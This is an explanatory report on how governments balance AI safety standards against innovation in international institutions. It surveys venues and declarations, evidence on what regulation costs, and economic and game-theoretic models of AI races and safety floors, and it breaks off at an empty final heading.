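# How governments trade off AI safety standards and innovation in international institutions

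## What governments are negotiating, and in which institutions

Governments have been negotiating international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2019, at summits, in the United Nations, in technical standards committees, and in groups that the United States and China have each built around themselves. Because these governments also compete to develop and sell AI, each has to decide how much safety to demand of every country, including its own, and how much freedom to keep for its own companies.

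Two declarations from 2026 differ widely in how many countries backed them and how specific their commitments are. At a summit in New Delhi on 19 February, 90 countries, the European Union (EU) and a UN agricultural fund endorsed a text in which every measure is voluntary. The endorsers listed by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) include the United States, China, Russia and Iran. In Paris on 9 November, only nine states and nine companies signed the more specific *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands. In it, developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) promise to have mechanisms for shutting their models down, even during training and internal use, and governments promise to give whistleblowers confidential channels. The United States, China and India did not sign.

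Such texts differ in breadth (how many states join, and which ones) and depth (how far members have to do things they would not have done anyway). The New Delhi text clearly had breadth. The Paris text probably has more depth, though its specific wording doesn't prove it. Developers agree to support independent evaluation "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could arguably do without changing what it does.

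### Kinds of agreement

A safety baseline is a minimum safety requirement that several countries apply to AI developers or systems. The EU has set one in law, with rules on AI models that cover all 27 member states and became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Governments can also write a baseline into a treaty, a declaration or a standard, and the form they pick affects who is willing to join.

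A technical standard is a published specification of how to build, test or manage a product. The Croatian standards body HZN formally defines it as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". For example, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Their joint AI committee has since added a standard for the firms that audit and certify such organisations, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025). Companies follow these standards by choice, or because a customer or a law requires it.

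Soft law covers declarations, principles and codes that states or companies accept without legal obligation. One example is the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The principles are part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which, like all OECD Recommendations, has no legal force, only "an expectation that Adherents will do their best" to implement it.

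A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and signing is a much smaller step than ratifying. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, as JURIST reported in *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

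Agreements also differ in who may join. Multilateral agreements are open to all states on equal terms. One example is the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024 and which led to a UN dialogue on AI. Plurilateral agreements are made among a chosen group. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The Council of Europe treaty is somewhere between the two, because a regional body wrote it but states outside Europe can join, as the think tank GPPi points out.

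### The venues

These negotiations overlap a great deal. Tanner and colleagues report that within about six weeks in summer 2026, leaders of the G7 (seven large advanced economies) had a working lunch with AI executives at Évian, all 193 UN members met in Geneva, and China hosted its World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In September, ministers of the G20 (19 large economies, the EU and the African Union) agreed on a statement on innovation at a meeting in North Carolina (G20, 2026).

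Government testing institutes have their own network, which has ten members and was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The new name includes "measurement, evaluation and science" but not "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces the network's first joint guidance, which advises outside evaluators on how to test models and compare results.

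| Venue | Who belongs | What it can produce | Does the result bind? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments and organisations that the host invites | Declarations, company pledges | No | India's Ministry of External Affairs |
| G7 | Seven advanced economies, with the EU taking part | Leaders' declarations, a reporting scheme for companies | No | Tanner and colleagues |
| OECD | 38 members; other states may adhere to its texts | Recommendations, shared definitions, binding decisions | The AI Principles do not | OECD |
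| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Statements, shared principles | No | G20 |
| United Nations | 193 member states | Resolutions, a Global Dialogue, reports by a scientific panel | The dialogue and the reports do not | Tanner and colleagues |
| Council of Europe | 46 members; others may join its treaties | Treaties | Yes, for states that ratify, once in force | Council of Europe |
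| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies: 49 participating and 26 observing on AI | Technical standards | Only where a law or contract requires them | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 |
| Testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Evaluation methods, guidance | No | UK AISI |
| US-led: Pax Silica | 24 signatories | Declarations, supply-chain projects | The declaration does not | Tanner and colleagues |
| China-led: World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries that signed the founding agreement | A new organisation for cooperation on AI | The agreement sets up the body; Chinese officials describe a platform for cooperation | Tanner and colleagues |

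The United States and China both take part in only a few of these venues: the summits, the G20, the United Nations and ISO/IEC. China is outside the G7, the OECD and the testing network, and has not signed the Council of Europe treaty. A safety baseline covering both countries' companies would therefore most likely have to come from a venue with very wide membership, where it is hard to agree on anything specific. ISO/IEC is a partial exception because its AI standards are detailed, though they are voluntary. According to ISO, an American institute runs the secretariat of its AI committee. The committee first met in Beijing in 2018 and had published 40 standards by September 2025.

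### What the main governments want

American officials want light rules that each country writes for itself. The United States hosted the G20 in 2026, and in the group's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, ministers aim to apply existing sector rules first, write new ones only to fill gaps, and weigh the drawbacks of delayed adoption. The US government accepts some safety work at home if it is voluntary. A June 2026 executive order, as Tanner and colleagues describe it, provides for up to 30 days of government access to certain frontier models before release and states that it does not require licensing.

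China's leaders want an institution in which China has a central place. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The action plan that Chinese officials released in July 2026 lists security governance as one of eight areas of cooperation, alongside computing and open ecosystems.

The EU already has binding AI law, so it has an interest in other countries not undercutting it. In Geneva, the European Commission's representative, Roberto Viola, called for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Competitive pressure may be affecting the EU too, since it postponed its own duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months that same summer.

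In February 2025 the United Kingdom and the United States declined to sign a summit declaration in Paris (DW, 2025). British ministers have since moved towards shared minimum standards, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, describes Britain pitching itself as an honest broker. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact", to be agreed during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. The compact would cover human control, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use, and its hoped-for results include growth and good jobs.

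India's main concern is access to AI. The New Delhi text, from talks Indian diplomats hosted, has a section on "democratizing AI resources", meaning affordable computing, connectivity and tools for countries that do not build frontier models. On security, the text favours industry-led voluntary measures and policies that leave room for innovation.

### Why a government may want a minimum and a lead

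Most of these governments want both AI safety and a competitive advantage, and they have decent reasons for wanting both.

One reason governments negotiate shared safety standards is that a lead in AI does not protect a country from mistakes made abroad. If a foreign company releases a model that helps criminals attack hospitals, having better models at home does little for the victims. A national safety law may not reach that company while it stays out of the national market, but a minimum standard shared between countries might.

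Governments also have commercial reasons to agree on common rules. A country that regulates alone imposes costs on its own companies that foreign rivals avoid, while a common rule spreads those costs. Common rules can also save money, because a company that sells in thirty countries would rather pass one test than thirty. Even the G20 ministers, in a statement otherwise mostly about promoting innovation, saw value in reducing duplicate testing and in standards that avoid unnecessary obstacles to trade. Companies also need buyers to trust their products. When the UK government announced the testing network's new name, it presented evaluation as commercially useful by calling public trust vital to AI adoption.

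Governments can sincerely want a minimum safety standard and still disagree about where to set it. If a rule required six weeks of outside testing before the release of any frontier model, a country whose companies already test for that long would give up nothing and gain some assurance about everyone else. But the rule would delay every model by five weeks in a country whose companies test for only one, and that country's government may well suspect that this was the rule's purpose. A government that sees a few months' lead as a matter of national security will be even harder to persuade, unless it can be confident that its rivals are testing too.

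### The OECD AI Principles

The idea of covering safety and competition in one document predates the AI summits. On 22 May 2019, after a group of more than 50 experts had met four times, the OECD Council adopted what the OECD calls the first intergovernmental standard on AI. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the first adherents as the OECD's 36 members at the time and six other countries, including Argentina and Brazil. A month later, G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from the standard, which extended much of its content to China, India and Russia, none of them OECD members.

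The Recommendation has two halves. The first contains five principles for anyone who builds or runs AI:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values;
- transparency and explainability;
- robustness, security and safety;
- accountability.

The second half is for governments, and much of it is industrial policy. They should invest in research, widen access to data and computing, let companies try out systems in controlled environments, prepare workers, and cooperate across borders, including on technical standards. They should also review their regulations "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". In the preamble, the OECD's members go further and speak of turning trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace", so that companies compete on it as they do on price.

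The OECD AI Principles largely avoid ranking safety and innovation. They describe the principles as "complementary" and include no procedure for cases in which they conflict. The safety principle says that systems should not pose "unreasonable" risks, but sets no threshold for what is unreasonable. In 2024 the OECD Council added that people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that threatens undue harm, but the mechanisms for this should exist only "as appropriate". Each government therefore makes the trade-off for itself, which must have helped 42 of them to agree. Governments face no penalty for ignoring the principles. An OECD committee reports on how adherents are implementing them. Its next report is due within five years of the latest revision, and later reports can be up to ten years apart.

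The Principles have had some effect. The EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use the OECD's definition of an AI system in laws, frameworks or guidance, so governments that disagree about what to require roughly agree on what they are regulating. The OECD concluded in a 2024 review that adherents were implementing the Recommendation, though it was assessing its own work. Governments also still refer to the Principles. G20 ministers acknowledged the G20 version again in September 2026, though only in one sentence.

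The Recommendation's one argument that the two aims go together is that people take up AI more readily when they can trust it. That is plausible, but it concerns the demand for AI. The Recommendation contains no evidence on what safety requirements cost the companies that have to meet them.

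## Whether safety rules reduce innovation

The evidence is mixed on whether stricter AI safety rules reduce innovation, though governments often assume they do. Findings differ partly because a rule can affect companies in four ways. Complying costs money. Waiting for tests or approval delays products. Large companies can absorb fixed costs more easily than small ones, so a rule may protect them from competition. A rule can also help innovation if customers trust tested products more or if companies invest more once they know what the law requires.

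Most of the research is about rules that apply to many thousands of ordinary companies, so its findings may not hold for frontier-model safety rules, which apply to a few very rich ones.

### Cost estimates for the EU AI Act

The argument over compliance costs began when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. A study for the Commission, by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, estimated the cost at 17% of total AI investment costs, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, then published Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, which predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20% and that a small or mid-sized company using a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000.

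CEPS (2021) objected that the Center had misused its numbers. CEPS had estimated that a new quality management system (a company's documented procedures for keeping its products up to standard) would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center presumably got its figure by adding one year's maintenance to the top of that range, which comes to about €401,000. Only providers of high-risk AI need such a system, and only those without one would pay the full amount.

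The two sides also disagreed about how many companies that would be. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff thought it misleading to count the cost of quality management, because they said most companies making AI systems already had it. Mueller thought the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems the law would class as high-risk. Tech Monitor reported that Mueller also argued that the Commission's position undermined the need for the law, and that a spokesperson answered that people's safety and rights could not depend on companies' good will. The spokesperson had a point, because a legal minimum also constrains careless companies.

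Later estimates haven't settled the matter. In The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, about half of Mueller's yearly average. The article asks the EU to postpone the law.

None of these figures is very informative about frontier models. The closest estimate is in The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which covers the rules that the European Parliament wanted for general-purpose models. It estimates that compliance would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the capital cost of building such a model. This includes internal and external evaluations, technical documentation and quality management. The analysis assumes, fairly pessimistically, that five full-time staff work for three months on San Francisco salaries, and that the model fails its first external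 evaluation and needs a second.

For a model that costs $1 billion to build, even the top of that range would be about $13 million. Delay could easily cost more. If a company expected a new model to bring in an extra $100 million a month, a six-week delay would postpone about $140 million of revenue, though the company might recover some of it later. An accurate estimate of compliance costs can therefore leave out the main expense.

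### Apps and investment after the EU's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, has a longer record than the AI Act. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, so the missing apps included some that would have become popular. Using a model of how developers enter the market and what users choose, the economists estimated a long-run loss of 32% in consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay.

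Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google was responsible for much of the drop in apps. Google announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, which it had never done on such a scale. Its store lost 116,654 apps in a single day more than a month before GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar drop. Janßen and colleagues also lacked a good comparison group, because GDPR covers any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer is.

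The Oxford criticism badly weakens the claim that GDPR drove out a third of apps, but it matters less for a survey of 650 German developers that Janßen and colleagues ran in October 2019. One in seven developers said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. These answers are self-reported, but Google's purge can't explain them.

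Studies of investment have a better comparison group because they can compare European companies with American ones. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, published in *Marketing Science*, found that European technology ventures raised less money in fewer deals after the 2018 rollout, relative to ventures elsewhere. The effect was strongest for newer and data-related companies. An analysis by two economists, Jia and Wagman, found short-run falls of 26.1% in monthly deals and 33.8% in the average amount raised, according to PR Newswire.

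*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors in particular pulled back from the EU, although they partly compensated by joining deals with European lead investors. A chart in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows American investors' monthly EU deals falling from around 80 to 50 between 2014 and 2020, while their US deals rose from 200 to about 350. Some of Europe's relative decline may therefore reflect a US investment boom.

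Together, these studies make it likely that GDPR hurt some young companies, at least for a while. But GDPR restricted the use of data that many of them depended on for income. In the German survey, 38% of developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. A requirement to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities has no comparable effect on how its developer makes money.

### Size thresholds and waiting for approval

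French labour law offers a cleaner test of how regulation affects innovation, because many of its duties begin when a company reaches 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen compared companies on either side of that threshold. Companies just below it were less likely to innovate. They also responded less to growth in their export markets, which led other companies to patent more. Using a model, the economists estimated that the rules acted like a 2.6% tax on profits and cut innovation across the economy by about 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

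The entire loss was in incremental patents. A company that knows growth will bring new duties has little reason to pursue a small improvement, but a breakthrough is still worth pursuing. In a summary for general readers, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen add that they estimated only the costs of the regulations, which could still have net benefits if society values job security highly.

Frontier developers have far more than 50 employees, so the French result is more relevant to companies approaching the frontier. If safety duties began at a certain amount of computing power, some developers might stay just below it, and the leading companies would face fewer challengers. Duties that rise gradually with a model's capabilities would give companies less reason to stay below a threshold.

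The closest comparison for delays is medical software, which needs approval before sale in the EU. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* identifies eight obstacles, including a shortage of approved assessors, missing guidance and limits on software updates. The paper does not examine whether patients became safer. Limits on updates would matter a great deal for AI because developers often revise their models. A shortage of assessors could also mean a long wait for a short test.

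### Measurements specific to AI

Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a 2025 survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements. Sixty percent had made no such changes. Developers mostly blamed data handling and safety checks, so the survey does not measure the effect of safety checks alone.

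Patent studies are more reassuring. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) used 4.7 million European patent applications to examine GDPR, the EU's climate programme and the AI Act. European patenting did not fall after any of them. In 2021, core AI patents were 97.9% above their 2016–2020 average in the EU and 78.6% above it in the United States.

The AI result is weak evidence, however, because 2021 is when the Commission proposed the AI Act, three years before its adoption. Tomić and Dragičević also compared the EU with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed a similar path before 2021. The difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.58), and they acknowledge that having only one year of later data prevents stronger claims. The EU was also subsidising AI and chips at the time.

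Their GDPR result is hard to interpret. European privacy patents grew by 22.6%, against 47.4% in the United States. But among patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, which they treat as higher in quality, European growth was higher, at 70.9% against 44.2%. The patents are for computer security and encryption, which a privacy law encourages companies to buy, so their growth is compatible with losses among apps that depended on personal data.

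Tomić and Dragičević also estimate that regulation explains only 1.7% of the gap between European and American research spending, and the margin of error includes zero. Industry mix, public research funding and fragmented capital markets each explain far more. This is good evidence against blaming regulation for all of Europe's innovation problem, but it is less informative about AI safety because the study measures regulation with a general OECD index of product-market rules.

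*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined six years of data on approvals, patents and venture funding for healthcare devices that use AI. Nearly all of the data showed no sustained, statistically significant change after the EU announced the AI Act. Like the patent study, this one measures reactions to a law that companies did not yet have to obey. The EU's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, too recently for any of this research to measure their effect.

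### Jones's model of growth and catastrophic risk

Even a rule that greatly slows innovation may be worth having if it prevents a catastrophe. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) sets out the trade-off in a simple economic model, in which a society must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but could kill everyone.

If the AI raises consumption at a rate g for T years, consumption per person grows from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT). Each year also carries a risk δ of extinction, so the probability of survival is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that survivors then enjoy the higher consumption forever.

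Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as

g > δ × v(c),

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v(c) is about 6. As people get richer, v(c) rises, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. Society should stop when v(c) reaches g/δ.

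How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which Jones writes as γ. With a higher γ, the benefit of extra consumption shrinks faster as people get richer. If AI produces 10% growth a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should stop when v(c) reaches 10.

With γ = 1 and today's consumption set to 1, v(c) = 6 + ln c. This reaches 10 when ln c = 4, so consumption has to grow about 55-fold. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 33%. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when the cumulative risk of extinction is 4%.

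| Risk aversion (γ) | Growth in consumption at 1% yearly risk | Years of use | Total extinction risk | Best choice at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% | Stop at once |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% | Stop at once |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% | Stop at once |

At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below today's value of 6, so in the model it is best not to run the AI at all. Jones stresses that the risk figures are made up. The model is useful for showing how sharply the right policy depends on them.

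In a second version, the risk comes all at once when society adopts the AI. With γ = 2, society should accept at most a 4.9% chance of extinction in return for 10% growth. Even infinite consumption would justify at most a 7.1% chance, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to 29%.

Jones leaves out spending on safety, but the formula suggests why it matters. In the case with a 2% yearly risk, if a rule halved the risk but slowed growth from 10% to 8%, g/δ would rise from 5 to 8, and the best choice would change from stopping immediately to continuing for some time. The rule would make using the AI worthwhile, even though it would slow growth in each year of use.

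The model also suggests why governments may disagree about a safety baseline even when they agree on the facts. Jones points out that poorer people gain more from extra consumption and would accept greater risks to get it. A poor country's government might therefore reasonably prefer a looser baseline than a rich country's, although extinction would affect both countries.

### When slower adoption is better

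*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology whose dangers aren't yet known. In its model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some of the sectors that switched can't switch back. The damage is greater when the technology is more capable.

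A sector should switch to the technology when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is, how likely the sector is to be stuck with the technology, and how much damage would follow. As years pass without a disaster, people have reason to think that a disaster is less likely, so more sectors should switch. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up.

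When potential damages are large, a technology that improves faster should generally spread more slowly. Its potential damages also grow faster, and most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of their total value. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example that assumes a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous and a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

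In sectors where damages would be small, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption. This supports rules that vary by use. Acemoglu and Lensman propose keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough, while leaving other sectors free to adopt it. Some intervention is useful because companies bear only part of the damage they may cause, so they adopt the technology too quickly on their own.

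The case for delay depends heavily on the model's assumption that society learns about the danger at the same rate however little it uses the technology. If people learn mainly from use, they learn less by waiting, and limited trials make more sense. Both models also have a single decision-maker for the whole society, whereas real governments have to consider what their rivals will do.

### The case for early testing and the case for waiting

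The best argument that testing helps innovation is that some buyers can't judge AI for themselves. A hospital that can't tell a safe diagnostic model from a dangerous one may buy neither, but a credible outside test could let it buy the safe one. Developers may also invest with more confidence when they know which requirements will last. Acemoglu and Lensman provide some theoretical support, finding that faster adoption may be the best policy if regulation can prevent misuse.

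The evidence for this argument is limited. Economists have found some support for the idea that good regulation stimulates innovation, as Tomić and Dragičević note in their review, but still dispute whether the gains exceed the costs. None of the studies above measures whether safety tests have increased the use of frontier models.

The best argument against early rules is that governments may require the wrong things. Winter and Bullock discuss the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the law, in *Radical Optionality*. For example, the European Commission proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, and the European Parliament later had to work out rules for general-purpose models. An international agreement could be even harder to correct, because many governments would have to approve each change.

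Governments could instead make companies pay for harm after it happens. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios, though the best approach depends on how large the harm could be relative to the benefits. But liability cannot cover the full damage from a catastrophe if it exceeds everything the company owns.

The worry about early rules is strongest when a law specifies a particular test, threshold or technical method. It is much weaker for a general duty to test for dangerous abilities and report the results, because such a duty leaves room for the tests to improve.

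### Which rules appear costly and which cheap

For frontier developers, the cheapest rules are probably those that require testing, documentation and incident reporting while they prepare a model for release. The expense is mostly staff time, which is a tiny part of a frontier model's budget. The same duties could be a serious burden for a company with ten employees, so exempting small developers avoids much of the expense.

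Rules appear to hinder innovation more when every release or update needs approval from assessors who are in short supply, when companies can't tell what the law requires, or when a rule takes away something their income depends on. Broad limits on adoption do more harm still, because the whole economy loses benefits. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, such limits are justified mainly where the damage could be severe and hard to reverse.

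The burden of a fixed waiting period before release is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on whether a company's rivals also have to wait.

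## How a race lowers safety, and what a shared minimum would change

In a race, rivals accept more risk than they otherwise would because they fear falling behind. Economists and political scientists study such races using game theory, working out what each side will do given what it expects the others to do. Their models help show when a shared safety minimum would lower the risk and who would have a reason to break it, but they can't predict the odds of a real disaster.

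### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

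A team gets a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. By going just below that, the laggard would win and get a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The laggard will therefore accept second place as long as

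(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and e = 1, its safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.5 instead, its safety level rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%.

The risk would also fall if safety slowed teams less. If complete safety slowed a team half as much, a lead of 0.2 would protect the leader as much as a lead of 0.4 does now, and the risk would fall from 80% to 60%.

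Adding teams raises the risk when all teams know each other's capabilities. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e = 1, the paper's formula gives an average risk of 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

### Adding a safety floor

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a minimum safety level, so the analysis below extends their model. Suppose an agreement forces both teams to choose a safety level of at least m.

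Without a shared minimum, the laggard's safety level is (1 − e)Δ/e, which is Δ below the leader's. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive the same levels for both teams as a special case of a more general model. A shared minimum, m, changes the outcome only if it is above the laggard's level. The laggard can then no longer threaten to go below m, so the leader can raise its own safety to m + Δ and still win.

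With a lead of 0.2 and a floor of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.7 and the risk is 30%. The table compares the outcomes.

| Case (lead of 0.2) | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Risk of disaster | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor, e = 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |
| No floor, e = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Floor of 0.5, e = 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 30% | 0.7 | 0 |
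| Floor of 0.5, e = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 30% | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Floor of 0.5, laggard secretly cheats, e = 1 | 0.7 | Just under 0.5 | Just over 50% | 0 | Almost 0.5 |
| Floor of 0.5, laggard secretly cheats, e = 0.5 | 0.7 | Just under 0.5 | Just over 50% | About 0.25 | Almost 0.5 |

If both teams obey the floor, the leader still wins, because both give up the same amount of speed. The laggard is no worse off, and with e = 0.5 it is better off, since it would rather see its rival succeed than suffer a disaster. Each further increase of 0.1 in the floor would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, until the risk reached zero at a floor of 0.8.

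This result no longer holds if the laggard can cheat. If the leader trusts the agreement and chooses 0.7, the laggard can win by secretly going just below 0.5. It benefits from doing so whenever m > (1 − e)(m + Δ), which simplifies to m > (1 − e)Δ/e. The floor binds under the same condition, so in this model any floor that changes the laggard's behaviour also gives it a reason to cheat, unless the leader can detect and penalise cheating.

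If the laggard cheats slightly, the risk rises from 30% to just over 50%. Mistrust can raise it further. If the leader suspects cheating and lowers its own safety to the agreed minimum, the laggard can still win by setting its safety just below 0.3, which raises the risk to just over 70%. If both then ignore the agreement, the risk returns to 80% when e = 1.

The country leading the race has no reason to break a minimum safety standard that its rival obeys, because it can exceed the minimum and still win. It should therefore want such a standard more than its rival does, provided it trusts the rival to comply. The United States has still been reluctant, perhaps because American officials doubt that China would comply or think the danger is much smaller than in the model.

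### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that more information can make a race more dangerous, because a leader that can see a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. For two teams with e = 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give no risk if neither team knows either capability, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if each knows both.

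Emery-Xu and colleagues make the model more realistic by adding luck, so the team with the higher score is likely but not certain to win. They call a race decisive if a small advantage makes victory much more likely. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety then does more to improve a team's chance of winning.

Luck also changes how information affects risk. Making capabilities public lowers the risk if a race isn't very decisive, mainly because laggards who learn they are far behind stop cutting corners. It raises the risk if the race is very decisive and enmity is high. In the paper's numerical example, the effect reverses at a level of decisiveness where a score advantage of 0.2 gives about a 77% chance of winning.

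Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. In the space race, though, it was public knowledge that made the Americans hurry, because the launch of Sputnik showed them that they had a close rival.

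These results are about knowing a rival's capability, but enforcing a minimum safety standard requires knowing the rival's precautions. The two are hard to separate in practice because a test for dangerous abilities also reveals how capable a model is. Governments might therefore want inspectors to report only whether a model passed and to keep its scores private.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's work, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. This makes both sides less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This kind of race probably describes AI better, since several companies run powerful models at once.

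### Laggards and half-safe technology

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a close race isn't always the most dangerous kind, although it is in the basic model. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. Each state repeatedly chooses whether to deploy the technology now, deploy a weaker version that it already knows how to use more safely, or wait until it understands the technology better.

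If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance of winning, the laggard waits and the risk is lower than in a close race. But a capable laggard facing a bitter rival may gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so it becomes more careful. The leader may also take more risk to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

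*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the idea that being behind encourages risk-taking, though players in a laboratory game have far less at stake than governments.

Stafford and colleagues also show that safety research can increase overall risk, although large enough improvements in safety reduce it. If the most powerful version of a technology becomes somewhat safer, a state may deploy it when it would otherwise have used a weaker version or waited. A safety baseline that limits the total risk of a deployed system would restrain this effect, but one that only requires a particular safeguard might not, because developers could add the safeguard and then deploy something more dangerous.

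If the laggard is the side most tempted to break an agreement, the leader could reward the laggard for complying. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides do better by keeping the pact, so it needs no outside enforcement.

### Rules on safety and rules on speed

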